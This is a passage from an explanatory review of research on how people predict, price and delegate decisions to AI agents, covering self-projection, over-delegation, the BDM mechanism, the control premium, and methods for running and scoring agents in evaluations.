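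It is reasonable for people to predict an AI's choices from their own preferences when they have little else to go on, since they are human and the AI learned from text that humans wrote. But if that were the whole explanation, people who know AI better should do it less, and He and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants who used generative AI at least two days a week projected their preferences about as much as the others. Their predictions were also no more accurate, with a typical error of about 34 points when every problem is put on a scale from 0 to 100. The 11% of participants who copied text from the screen, perhaps to ask a chatbot, made errors about 15% smaller.

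This is limited evidence about the effect of experience with AI. People decide for themselves how much to use AI, and someone who uses a chatbot mainly for writing rarely sees it bet or give money away. Participants also received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people's beliefs would become more accurate after they watched an agent choose for them.

### Predicting other people

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other participants instead of the AI's. The new participants projected their own tastes onto other people about as much as the earlier participants had projected theirs onto the AI. On average, the slopes for the AI were 0.87 times as large as those for people.

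When participants predicted other people's choices, however, their average predictions were close to the truth. They predicted that 56% of people would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. They predicted an average bet of 33 tokens in the first problem, and the actual average was 31. Generous participants guess too high and selfish ones guess too low, so their errors largely cancel. The errors can't cancel when they predict an AI that chooses differently from people in general.

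The follow-up suggests that participants may not have been aware of GPT-4o's generosity, even though their predictions moved slightly towards it. In the main experiment, participants gave away 27 of 100 tokens and predicted that the AI would give 32. In the follow-up, participants gave 20 and predicted that other people would give 24, so they added about as much for strangers as the first group had added for the AI. For the delayed payment and the prisoner's dilemma, however, predictions about the AI differed more from participants' own choices than predictions about other people did. These comparisons are rough because the two groups took part eight months apart.

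### A model of both errors

He and colleagues describe the two kinds of projection with two numbers. Let $a$ be the principal's own ideal choice, $\bar a$ the average person's ideal choice, and $b$ the AI's bias, meaning the difference between what it chooses and $\bar a$. The AI chooses $\bar a + b$, but the principal expects

$$\bar a + r\,b + \rho\,(a - \bar a).$$

Here $r$ is the share of the AI's bias that a person foresees, and $\rho$ is the share of her own peculiarity that she wrongly attributes to the AI. She predicts perfectly if $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0$. If $r = 0$, she expects the AI to choose like the average person when $\rho = 0$ and exactly as she would when $\rho = 1$.

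In the problem of giving away 100 tokens, $r$ was about 0.20 and $\rho$ about 0.35. The average person gave 27.3 tokens and the AI gave 21.7 more than that. The model says that someone who would give nothing expects the AI to give

$$27.3 + 0.20 \times 21.7 - 0.35 \times 27.3 \approx 22 \text{ tokens},$$

while someone who would give 50 expects it to give about 40. The AI gave 49 for both of them.

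People's predictions also gave weight to what the average person would do. If they had mixed only their own choice and the AI's true choice, $r$ and $\rho$ would have added up to 1, but the sums were between 0.28 and 0.60. This is why the model needs two numbers.

### How mistaken beliefs lead to over-delegation

The participants in this experiment never handed over a decision, so He and colleagues used theory to work out what the participants' beliefs would lead to. An invented example, loosely based on their model, illustrates the result.

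Suppose the right connection time depends on the airport, and being $h$ hours off costs a traveler $h^2$ dollars. She can book her usual connection without checking the airport, which costs her $16 on average. She can spend time worth $6 finding out what the airport requires, then book the right connection. Or she can delegate to an agent that knows every airport but prefers cheap fares, so it books connections that are too long. Her own tastes are average, so only $r$ matters, and in this example it is 0.2.

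| | Old agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours too long | 15 | 10 |
| Hours too long that she expects | 3 | 2 |
| Loss from delegating that she expects | $9 | $4 |
| True loss from delegating | $225 | $100 |
| What she does | Looks it up | Delegates |
| What it costs her | $6 | $100 |

The improved agent is better on every trip, but switching to it leaves the traveler $94 worse off. With the old agent, she expects to lose $9 without looking up the airport, so she spends $6 to look it up. With the improved agent, she expects to lose only $4, so she stops looking it up. A traveler who judged both agents correctly would spend the $6 each time.

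She should delegate only if the agent's error is below $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ hours, but she delegates whenever a fifth of the error is below 2.4 hours, so she accepts any error up to about 12 hours. An upgrade harms her if it reduces the agent's error from above 12 hours to between 2.4 and 12 hours. Further improvement reduces the harm, and below 2.4 hours she is right to delegate. He and colleagues prove that an improvement can hurt people this way only by changing how much they delegate.

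Projecting one's own tastes has a similar effect. Suppose the agent is unbiased but books the same connection for everyone, and $\rho$ is 0.4. A nervous traveler wants three hours more than most people do. She expects to be only 1.8 hours short, at a cost of $3.24, so she delegates. She loses $9, when looking it up would have cost $6. Another traveler wants five hours more than most people do. She expects to be three hours short, at a cost of $9, so she looks it up for $6 and ends up better off than the first traveler, even though her taste is more unusual.

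The squared loss makes these mistakes look dramatic, because someone who expects an error to be a fifth of its actual size expects only a twenty-fifth of the actual loss. A real traveler would also notice a ten-hour wait after a trip or two. The long-run harm depends on what people learn from an agent's successes and failures.

### Learning from one success or failure

People judge one another's mistakes by how easy the task was. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 70% and 10%. The weak student is six times as likely to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 50%). Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of weakness, and for similar reasons solving a hard one is strong evidence of ability.

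Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI the way they reason about other people. They used 414 math problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and people solved 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, so failing an easy problem was no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. They paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. For each ten-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for people, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. After learning how ChatGPT had done on another problem, participants lowered their predictions more if it had failed an easy one and raised them more if it had solved a hard one.

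This way of thinking makes it hard to see that an AI can be better at one task and worse at another. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box" (p = 0.016). Using the AI for everything reduces accuracy only slightly. On ten easy and ten hard problems, it yields 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan.

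The same reasoning can also make people delegate too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expecting parents some failures of Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Half saw answers that missed the question in an understandable way, and half saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, an understandable failure might explain where to install one, while a strange failure might discuss baby food brands. Of those who saw the understandable failures, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones (p = 0.005). Dreyfuss and Raux regard the difference as a mistake because Dewey was highly accurate overall. That seems right for Dewey, but a parent who knows nothing else about a chatbot could reasonably wonder whether strange failures are more common in bad chatbots.

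Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge its chances of answering another correctly. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to moral philosophy. Participants received a flat $2.50, regardless of accuracy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change their minds about the model's chances on the second.

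Vafa and colleagues point out that a model that answers more questions correctly can still do worse on the questions people give it. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it gets right. Users of the second may conclude that it is good at math and give it all three subjects, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

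Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's confidence fitted the models' performance. GPT-4 scored best of the eight when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, and worst when they needed to be 99% confident. But the scores at 99% were nearly identical, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392. At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong, not on how many it got wrong. People gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca, the weakest model, about 61% on those it failed. If GPT-4 failed 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca failed 60, people would still misplace far more confidence in Alpaca in total.

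### How quickly beliefs change

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people completed ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or delegated to an AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated again how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants could earn up to £3 for performance, but the paper describes no payment for accurate beliefs.

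To apply Bayes' rule, one has to know how firmly someone holds her initial belief. Biswas and colleagues inferred this from what participants said they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers should, after one correct answer, move up by

$$\frac{100 - 60}{4 + 1} = 8 \text{ points}.$$

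Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes (0.52 of the step), which here would be about four points. They may have been truly reluctant to change their minds. But when they answered the hypothetical questions, they may also have misjudged how they would react, and those errors would make the estimated fraction too small.

Among people equally confident in their own ability, those whose belief about the AI was ten points higher had about 21% higher odds of delegating, the difference between a 50% chance and about a 55% chance. Because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, some of this association may reflect a general fondness for AI.

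People who ended one task with a belief ten points higher started the next with a belief about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as carryover between tasks, but some people may just be more optimistic about every task, and the relationship was no longer significant when each person was compared only with herself. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right began the next task about five points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% right. This fits with *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't.

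### Findings about models and findings about people

GPT-4o, ChatGPT 3.5 and the models that Vafa and colleagues tested are old, so results that depend on those models' behavior, especially $r$, may not hold for newer ones. He and colleagues compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models of the time. People had predicted that the AI would give away 32 of 100 tokens. GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89. The same prediction was almost exactly right for one model and badly wrong for the other two.

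Self-projection is more likely to last, as He and colleagues argue, because the slope compares people with one another and doesn't depend on what the AI chose. The tendency to judge an AI by its mistakes on easy problems is also a fact about people, and so is their slow updating, which Biswas and colleagues measured without a real model. Whether such reasoning misleads people still depends on the model. If a future AI failed mostly on problems that people also find hard, judging it like a person would work well. People's habits may also change as they see more agents at work. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, which used a newer model, people still misjudged which version of the agent was more accurate.

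GPT-4o also knew nothing about the user. An agent that has read a user's instructions should choose more as she would, so she is right to expect its choices to reflect her tastes to some extent. To measure how much users overestimate this, an evaluator can fit the same line to their predictions and to their agents' actual choices. If users who give ten tokens more expect their agents to give four more, and the agents actually give three more, the users overestimate the difference by only one token.

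An evaluator can compare saved predictions with a new model's choices at almost no cost, as He and colleagues did. But people may expect something different from a newer agent, so the evaluator should also collect new predictions from people who know which agent they are judging. Paying 300 participants the average amount from He and colleagues' experiment costs about $1,250 before the recruitment site's fees.

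### Scoring an agent's predictability

These experiments give an evaluator a second way to score an agent, which is how well its users can tell what it will do. Consider two invented agents that each face 100 decisions. The first matches its principals on 80 of them, but its principals expect a match every time and delegate everything. The second matches on only 75, but its principals foresee 20 of the 25 mismatches and make those decisions themselves. If a mismatch costs $8 and deciding for oneself costs $2, the totals are

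$$\text{first agent: } 20 \times \$8 = \$160, \qquad \text{second agent: } 5 \times \$8 + 20 \times \$2 = \$80.$$

The agent with the lower match rate costs its principals half as much. Their average expectation wouldn't reveal this advantage, because someone can know that an agent is right 75% of the time without knowing which decisions it gets right, so the evaluator has to ask about individual decisions.

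Predictability needs a baseline, as the match rate does. A principal who assumes that the agent will always pick her own favorite is right exactly as often as the agent matches her. Principals predict about 80% of the first agent's choices correctly, which they could achieve with that assumption alone. They predict about 95% of the second agent's choices correctly, 20 points above its match rate, so they must know something about how that agent differs from them.

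## Measuring whether people hand over a decision, and at what price

An evaluator has to observe whether people delegate a decision, because their beliefs about how well an agent would choose don't settle it. A traveler who thinks an agent would pick her favorite itinerary three times in four may still insist on booking for herself, while another who thinks it would do so only half the time may gladly delegate to save an evening.

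An evaluator can let the traveler choose between booking her next trip herself and having an agent book it, let her choose between two agents, or ask what she would pay for access to one. Suppose that using the new agent is worth $2 more to her than booking the trip herself, and using the old agent is worth $3 less. If the new agent were free, she would choose it over both the old agent and booking the trip herself, but she would turn it down at $5 a trip. If the evaluator offered only the old agent, she would book the trip herself.

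A choice between two agents can't show that a person wants either one. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 56% of participants picked the more accurate agent when the two differed in accuracy, but nobody could decline both.

When a traveler chooses between making a decision herself and delegating it to an agent, making it herself should require real work. To calculate a match rate, the evaluator has already had her choose between the same itineraries. If keeping the decision just means reusing those choices, it takes her no more time, so delegating no longer saves time, which is one of the main reasons for having an agent. The evaluator should instead ask about a new set of trips that she would still have to look through.

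People can also give up something other than money for help with a decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants with ten tasks chose whether to talk to an AI chatbot about the current task or save the conversation for the last one. Their choices show which tasks they most wanted help with, but not whether they would give up anything else for it. The experimenters carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants. If each of the nine possible choices was equally likely to be selected, each had about a 1 in 900 chance of being carried out. Such a low chance may weaken the incentive to choose carefully, but deciding whether to chat takes much less thought than comparing itineraries.

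### The BDM mechanism

If the evaluator simply asks for a price and charges it, the traveler has a reason to name less than the agent is worth to her. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, published in 1964, removes this reason by letting chance set the price:

1. The evaluator gives the traveler $20 to keep or spend.
2. She learns that a computer will draw a price between $0 and $20, with every price equally likely.
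3. She states the most she would pay for the agent to book her next trip.
4. The computer draws the price.
5. If the price is no higher than her statement, she pays the drawn price and the agent books.
6. If the price is higher, she keeps her $20 and books the trip herself.

Suppose the agent's help is worth $12 to her. The table shows what she gains or loses at four possible prices.

| Price drawn | She states $8 | She states $12 | She states $16 |
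|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Buys, gains $7 | Buys, gains $7 | Buys, gains $7 |
| $10 | Doesn't buy | Buys, gains $2 | Buys, gains $2 |
| $14 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys, loses $2 |
| $18 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

If she states $8, she misses a good deal at $10, and if she states $16, she ends up with a bad deal at $14. Stating $12 is at least as good as the other answers in every row, because her statement affects whether she buys but not the price she pays.

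As with the binarized scoring rule, small misstatements cost very little. If her true value is $v$ and she states $b$, she loses on average

$$\frac{1}{20}\int_b^v (v-p)\,dp = \frac{(v-b)^2}{40} \text{ dollars}.$$

That comes to 10 cents for being $2 off and 40 cents for being $4 off, and less if the draw also includes other decisions.

The price can come from any source that the participant can't influence. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalized chatbots, asked people what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The instructions promised access at the developers' "cost price" to anyone who bid at least that much for a randomly selected assistant. They also explained why bidding one's true maximum was best, and two questions tested whether people understood. Unlike a random draw, a hidden cost can seem guessable. Someone who feels sure that the cost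 is about $5 has no reason to care whether she bids $8 or $15.

What a price measures depends on what happens to people who don't buy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn 50 cents if they succeeded. Those who bid too low didn't do the task. Someone who expects to succeed 70% of the time with the tool and 60% without it should bid up to 35 cents (if she doesn't mind risk or effort), even though the tool adds only 5 cents to her expected earnings.

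Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered a plan that avoids this. Their participants count objects in pictures, and those who don't buy the AI's recommendations do the same 30 tasks without them, so the price covers only what the AI adds. The highest possible price may be too low, however. In one version a correct answer earns 25 cents and a wrong one loses 25 cents. For someone who attempts every task, an AI that raises her chance of being right by $d$ is worth

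$$30 \times d \times \$0.50 = \$15\,d.$$

The price never exceeds $1.05, so anyone who expects an improvement of more than seven percentage points does equally well with any bid of $1.05 or more. Bids therefore can't reliably distinguish people who expect an improvement of just over seven points from those who expect 30.

### Whether people understand it

An evaluator can test the mechanism on something whose value everyone knows. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell an item worth $2. Only 16.7% said $2. Cason and Plott concluded that some participants thought sellers would receive whatever price they asked for, in which case asking for more than $2 makes sense. Similarly, people who think they will pay whatever they bid could bid too little for access to an agent.

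Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, found even fewer correct answers (7.9%), but their further tests rejected this explanation. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who takes such answers at face value could mistake confusion for an unusual preference.

*The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth, 2023) asks whether the answers are at least useful for comparisons. Späth gave 150 participants in a German laboratory an object worth either 60 or 30 cents, with brief instructions and no examples. Only 13% of those with the 60-cent object and 5% of those with the 30-cent object gave a price that maximized their earnings. But participants did ask for more on average when the object was worth more, with a mean price of 73 cents for the 60-cent object and 54 cents for the 30-cent one.

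Späth recommends the method for comparing goods rather than valuing a single one. That seems right for ranking two agents, but not for measuring how much better one is, because a 30-cent difference in value produced only a 19-cent difference in price. Small stakes may partly explain this, since asking 73 cents for the 60-cent object cost the seller less than a cent on average.

Answers also depend on the range of possible prices. In a first experiment reported in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026), people selling an item worth $3 asked for about $2.68 when the highest possible price was $4, $3.41 when it was $6, and $5.45 in the widest range. Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023) write in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* that many experiments have found such effects when people state what they would pay, and that researchers can explain them as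 rational only if the mechanism itself momentarily changes what people want. An evaluator who compares two agents should therefore use the same range for both, and shouldn't compare the results with prices from a study that used a different range.

Careful explanation may help people answer correctly. Späth found more correct answers among people who spent longer reading the instructions, and he cites an experiment in Uganda in which about 86% of bids were rational. He suggests having people price an item of known value first, to check that they understand. In an evaluation of agents, participants could first price a card worth $3, see what their answer earned them, and try again.

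### A list of fixed prices

A price list asks for the same information through ordinary choices. Each row offers the traveler the agent at a fixed price, and she says yes or no:

| The agent books your next trip, and you | Her answer |
|---|---|
| receive $5 | Yes |
| pay nothing | Yes |
| pay $5 | Yes |
| pay $10 | Yes |
| pay $15 | No |
| pay $20 | No |

The evaluator draws one row at random and carries out her answer. She values the agent at between $10 and $15. The list gives only a range, but she doesn't have to come up with a number, and people tend to find lists easier to understand. The first row matters because some people prefer to book for themselves even when the agent is free, and a mechanism whose prices start at zero can't measure how strong that preference is.

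Brown and Healy's comparison of tables with separate screens suggests that seeing all the rows together can affect where people switch from yes to no. The evaluator can avoid this by showing each person a single, randomly chosen price. If 80% accept at no charge, 55% at $5 and 30% at $10, about a quarter of people value the agent between $5 and $10. This version is the simplest for participants, but it needs many more of them and doesn't reveal any one person's price.

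These methods work only if the evaluator carries out the result. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) described the BDM mechanism to participants and had them bid up to $15 of a bonus for premium access to the AI model whose writing they preferred. The researchers didn't carry out the purchases, so the paper treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivized. The bids are more like the answers of the 46% in Anthropic's market who said they would pay for an agent than like prices people actually paid.

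Hypothetical questions can still cover a wider range of activities. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about handing over everyday and work activities to AI. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final say. A single price for "an agent" would miss that distinction, but an evaluator can use two price lists, one for an agent that books on its own and one for an agent that asks first. The difference between a person's two prices shows how much they value the right to approve.

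### A low opinion of the agent or a taste for deciding

People who refuse an agent that charges nothing may think it would choose badly, or they may like making their own choices. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, separated these two explanations by measuring people's beliefs as well as their choices.

In the design described in their 2012 working paper, the two students in each pair were to take different ten-question quizzes. Each student first saw every question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would answer it correctly. To pay for accuracy, the experimenters used a relative of the BDM mechanism in which a computer draws a random probability instead of a random price. When the student's estimate was higher than the draw, she won $20 if the answer turned out to be correct. When it was not, she won $20 with the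 drawn probability.

Students then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered one of his. They took the quiz whichever bet they chose, so betting on the partner saved no effort. If a student's estimates are $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and $\pi_{\text{partner}}$, and relying on herself is worth an extra $c$ dollars to her, she bets on herself when

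$$20\,\pi_{\text{self}} + c > 20\,\pi_{\text{partner}}.$$

Someone who bets on herself at 50% against 54%, but not against 56%, has a $c$ of about $1.

If students had held accurate beliefs and had no taste for control, they would have bet on themselves half the time. According to the published article, their stated beliefs justified betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 6.4 percentage points of the excess and the control premium for 8.5. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from these bets, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the working paper.

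An evaluator who reported only that average would accurately describe hardly any of the students, because their premiums varied widely. By the working paper's stricter method, 45 of the 69 students whose choices followed a consistent rule had no measurable premium for relying on themselves. Eighteen paid an average of about $3 to rely on themselves, and six paid to avoid it.

The working paper also found a smaller gap (59.9% against 56.3%) among students who saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates made students less willing to make choices that clearly lost money. This adds to the earlier problem of when to ask for beliefs, because reminding people of their estimates may be enough to make them delegate more.

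*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures how much people value control without relying on their stated beliefs. A principal could keep control of a project and choose how much costly effort to put in, or hand it to a delegate. More effort made success more likely. The principal named the least effort from the delegate for which she would give up control. At that level, the two options should be equally attractive to her. Later, the same participants priced two lotteries with the same chances and payments as those options, but with nothing to decide. If a principal priced the delegate's lottery at $14 and her own at $12, she had demanded an extra $2 to give up control.

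Most participants priced the delegate's lottery higher, by about 17% on average. A general tendency to overstate prices wouldn't explain this difference, because it would affect both lotteries.

The delegates in both experiments were people, and evaluators can't assume that the same premium applies to an AI agent. An AI agent also saves people work, which makes them more willing to delegate. If the traveler's price for the agent is $12 and her beliefs imply that it would get her a fare $4 lower, the remaining $8 is the value of a free evening minus whatever she loses by not deciding.

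### Algorithm aversion

Researchers had long suspected that people hold machines to a harsher standard than humans, and in 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion. They found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. In a second set of experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

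*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets the second finding as a wish to have some part in the result. That interpretation fits the control premium, but a low opinion of the algorithm could also explain the finding. Someone who expects the algorithm to make a few absurd forecasts would want the right to correct them, whether or not she enjoys being involved.

Newer experiments don't show a general reluctance to rely on AI. Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues trusted AI advisers more than human ones, and those in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues relied on an AI that was nearly always wrong, even with money at stake. Biswas and colleagues found more delegation among people with more general trust in automation, while knowledge of AI made no reliable difference. People also delegated travel planning and picture questions more than grammar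 checking, the task on which the AI did worst. However, in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game, about a third of players never used the available AI to make a proposal. The older finding may well hold for people who have just watched a program fail, but it poorly predicts what people will do with an agent they haven't tried.

An evaluator can test whether people are reluctant to delegate to AI in particular by adding a human delegate to the design of Owens and colleagues. Suppose people bet on themselves until a human partner is five percentage points more likely to succeed than they are, but bet on themselves over an AI until it is eight points more likely. Five of those eight points then reflect a general preference for keeping control, and the other three reflect a dislike of relying on an AI. Without the human comparison, the evaluator would attribute all eight to algorithm aversion.

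### The effect of offering an agent and the effect of using it

Comparing the results of people who delegated with those of people who didn't can mislead. Suppose 200 travelers include 60% who are busy and 40% who are keen searchers. Busy travelers pay $500 for a trip when they book it themselves and $470 when the agent books it. Keen searchers always book for themselves and pay $440. The evaluator offers the agent to a randomly chosen half of the travelers.

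| | Offered the agent | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| 60 busy travelers | $470 (use it) | $500 |
| 40 keen searchers | $440 (don't use it) | $440 |
| Average of all 100 | $458 | $476 |

The agent lowers fares by $30 for everyone who uses it. But among the travelers with access, those who used it paid $30 more than those who didn't, because people who are bad at finding cheap flights are the most likely to hand over the search. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the agent appear to raise fares by $30.

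The two columns contain the same mix of people, so comparing their averages gives the effect of offering the agent, a saving of $18 per traveler. Economists call this the intent-to-treat effect. The whole saving comes from the 60% who used the agent, so the effect of using it is $18/0.6, or $30. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing who in the second column would have used it. If $Y$ is the average fare and $D$ the share using the agent, the general formula is

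$$\text{effect of using} = \frac{Y_{\text{offered}} - Y_{\text{not offered}}}{D_{\text{offered}} - D_{\text{not offered}}}.$$

The denominator accounts for people who find a similar agent elsewhere. If 10% of the second group did so, the evaluator would divide by 0.5.

Dividing by take-up is valid only if the evaluator made the offer at random and the offer discouraged no one from using an agent. The offer must also affect fares only through use of the agent. A traveler who looks at the agent's suggestion and then books the same flight herself counts as a non-user, although the offer saved her money, so dividing by take-up would wrongly attribute her saving to the users. One person's use must not affect anyone else, as it would if the agents bought up the cheap seats.

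The last assumption fails in the bargaining game, where Zhu and colleagues divided a 2.8-point gain by a take-up of 64.6% to get 4.3 points. Trades that players proposed without AI also created more value in games where others could delegate, so the 4.3 points include benefits from other people's agents. (The comparison group wasn't randomly assigned either.)

Even when the assumptions hold, the $30 applies only to people who use the agent because of the offer, so it can't be used to predict what would happen to the keen searchers if a company made everyone use the agent. Dividing also increases the uncertainty. If the $18 has a margin of error of $10, the $30 has one of about $17. A travel site deciding whether to add the agent needs the $18, because it can't make customers use the agent. A traveler who has already decided to delegate cares more about the $30.

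The random price in the BDM mechanism also decides who gets the agent. If every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, a traveler who states $12 gets it 60% of the time and one who states $4 gets it 20% of the time. Among people who stated about the same price, chance alone decides who gets the agent, so the evaluator can directly compare the fares of those who got it and those who didn't. If the agent saves $30 for people who would pay $12 but only $5 for those who would pay $4, the people who want it more also benefit more. If it saves both groups the same amount, the higher stated price probably reflects something else, such as a dislike of searching.

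Travelers who state $20 or more always get the agent, so they have no comparison group. Raising the top price to $40 would bring them into the comparison, but it would probably also raise the prices people state.

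## Running and scoring the agent

A traveler can lose money if she writes a vague instruction or states a price carelessly. The agent that books her ticket has nothing at stake, so incentive compatibility helps make only the human data trustworthy. To get trustworthy data from the agent, the evaluator has to control how it runs and compare its statements with its choices.

### Promising a model a reward

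*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising a model money makes it more accurate. The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and typing out distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt promised 50 cents for every correct answer, and another said there would be no pay. Two more repeated these statements but told the model it was a human participant. The fifth was neutral and did not mention pay or people.

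The models got 68.6% of answers right when promised money and 68.1% when told there was none. They got 68.5% or 68.6% right with the other three prompts. Each prompt produced 3,680 answers, so the half-point difference has a margin of error of about two points. The promise could have helped a little, but a large effect is very unlikely.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can vary how long it reasons. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because it performs the same computation whatever the prompt says about pay. The tasks also had right answers, and a promise of money might still change how a model chooses when there is no right answer, as between a safe option and a risky one. An evaluator should therefore leave such promises out unless the agent's users will make them too.

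### Keeping the agent the same

The evaluator can run the flight agent as follows:

1. She records the exact version of the model, its settings and its system prompt, which is the standing text that the model reads before the user's instruction.
2. She runs the agent once for each traveler and saves those choices for payment.
3. She runs every instruction several more times for scoring.
4. She reverses the order of the options in half of these runs, and tries several wordings of her own text.
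5. She keeps all the instructions and choices so that she can later replay them on a new model.

The first step requires more than a model's name, because a company may offer several versions under one name. Ellis and Huang report the dated identifier of their Claude model and note that they turned on extended thinking.

The extra runs matter because the agent may choose differently each time. If it picks the traveler's preferred ticket in 70% of runs, it should score 0.7 on that decision. Scoring by majority vote would overstate its performance, since a vote across 11 runs would pick her ticket 92% of the time. The traveler gets the result of one run, so the average is the right score unless the product itself takes a vote.

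Option order can matter too. An agent might pick a ticket in 80% of runs when it is listed first and 60% when it is listed second. An evaluator who always lists that ticket first would report 80% and miss the 20-point effect of position.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different prompt wordings to keep the task, content and answer format the same. In an evaluation of delegates, the traveler's instruction should also stay word for word, because her wording is part of the test. The paper adds that averaging over more questions, wordings and runs reduces the variation they cause, but averaging within one design can't remove the effect of choosing a particular model or temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). The evaluator should therefore report results for other models and temperatures alongside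 the main results.

### Reading probabilities instead of rerunning

Sometimes one run can do the work of many. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. If the agent has to answer "1" or "2", the evaluator can read the probabilities of those two tokens. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) did this with commercial models that reveal only the most likely tokens. It divided each probability by the sum of the two, so that the chance of choosing option 1 is

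$$b = \frac{P(\text{"1"})}{P(\text{"1"}) + P(\text{"2"})}.$$

Sun and Zhang (2025) prove in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that the average of $b$ over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses option 1. Once the model has written the text that precedes its choice, its chance of naming option 1 is exactly $b$, so averaging $b$ over all the texts it might have written gives the overall chance. The result requires the model to sample tokens at their original probabilities, which means a temperature of 1 and no exclusion of unlikely tokens.

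Let $c$ be 1 if a run chooses option 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + E[b(1-b)].$$

The last term is the random variation from the final draw, and reading the probability directly instead of drawing from it removes that variation. When Sun and Zhang used a model to simulate shoppers facing different prices, this cut the computation needed to about a twentieth.

How many runs the evaluator saves by reading token probabilities depends on whether the agent reasons before answering. If it answers immediately and $b$ is 0.7, a single run reveals the 70%, whereas estimating it to within five percentage points from choices alone takes about 320 runs. An agent that reasons first has often settled on an option by the time it names one. Then $b$ is close to 0 or 1 in every run, the last term is almost zero, and the evaluator has to rerun the agent anyway. Ellis and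 Huang's agents reasoned through each pair of lotteries, so reading token probabilities would probably have saved few runs.

### More runs or more people

Rerunning an agent is cheap, but it can't replace recruiting people. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variation in a model's scores into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from rerunning the model. The same arithmetic works with principals in place of questions. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance between principals in the agent's long-run match rate, and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between runs for the same principal. With $n$ principals and $K$ runs each, the average match rate has a standard error of

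$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2/K}{n}}.$$

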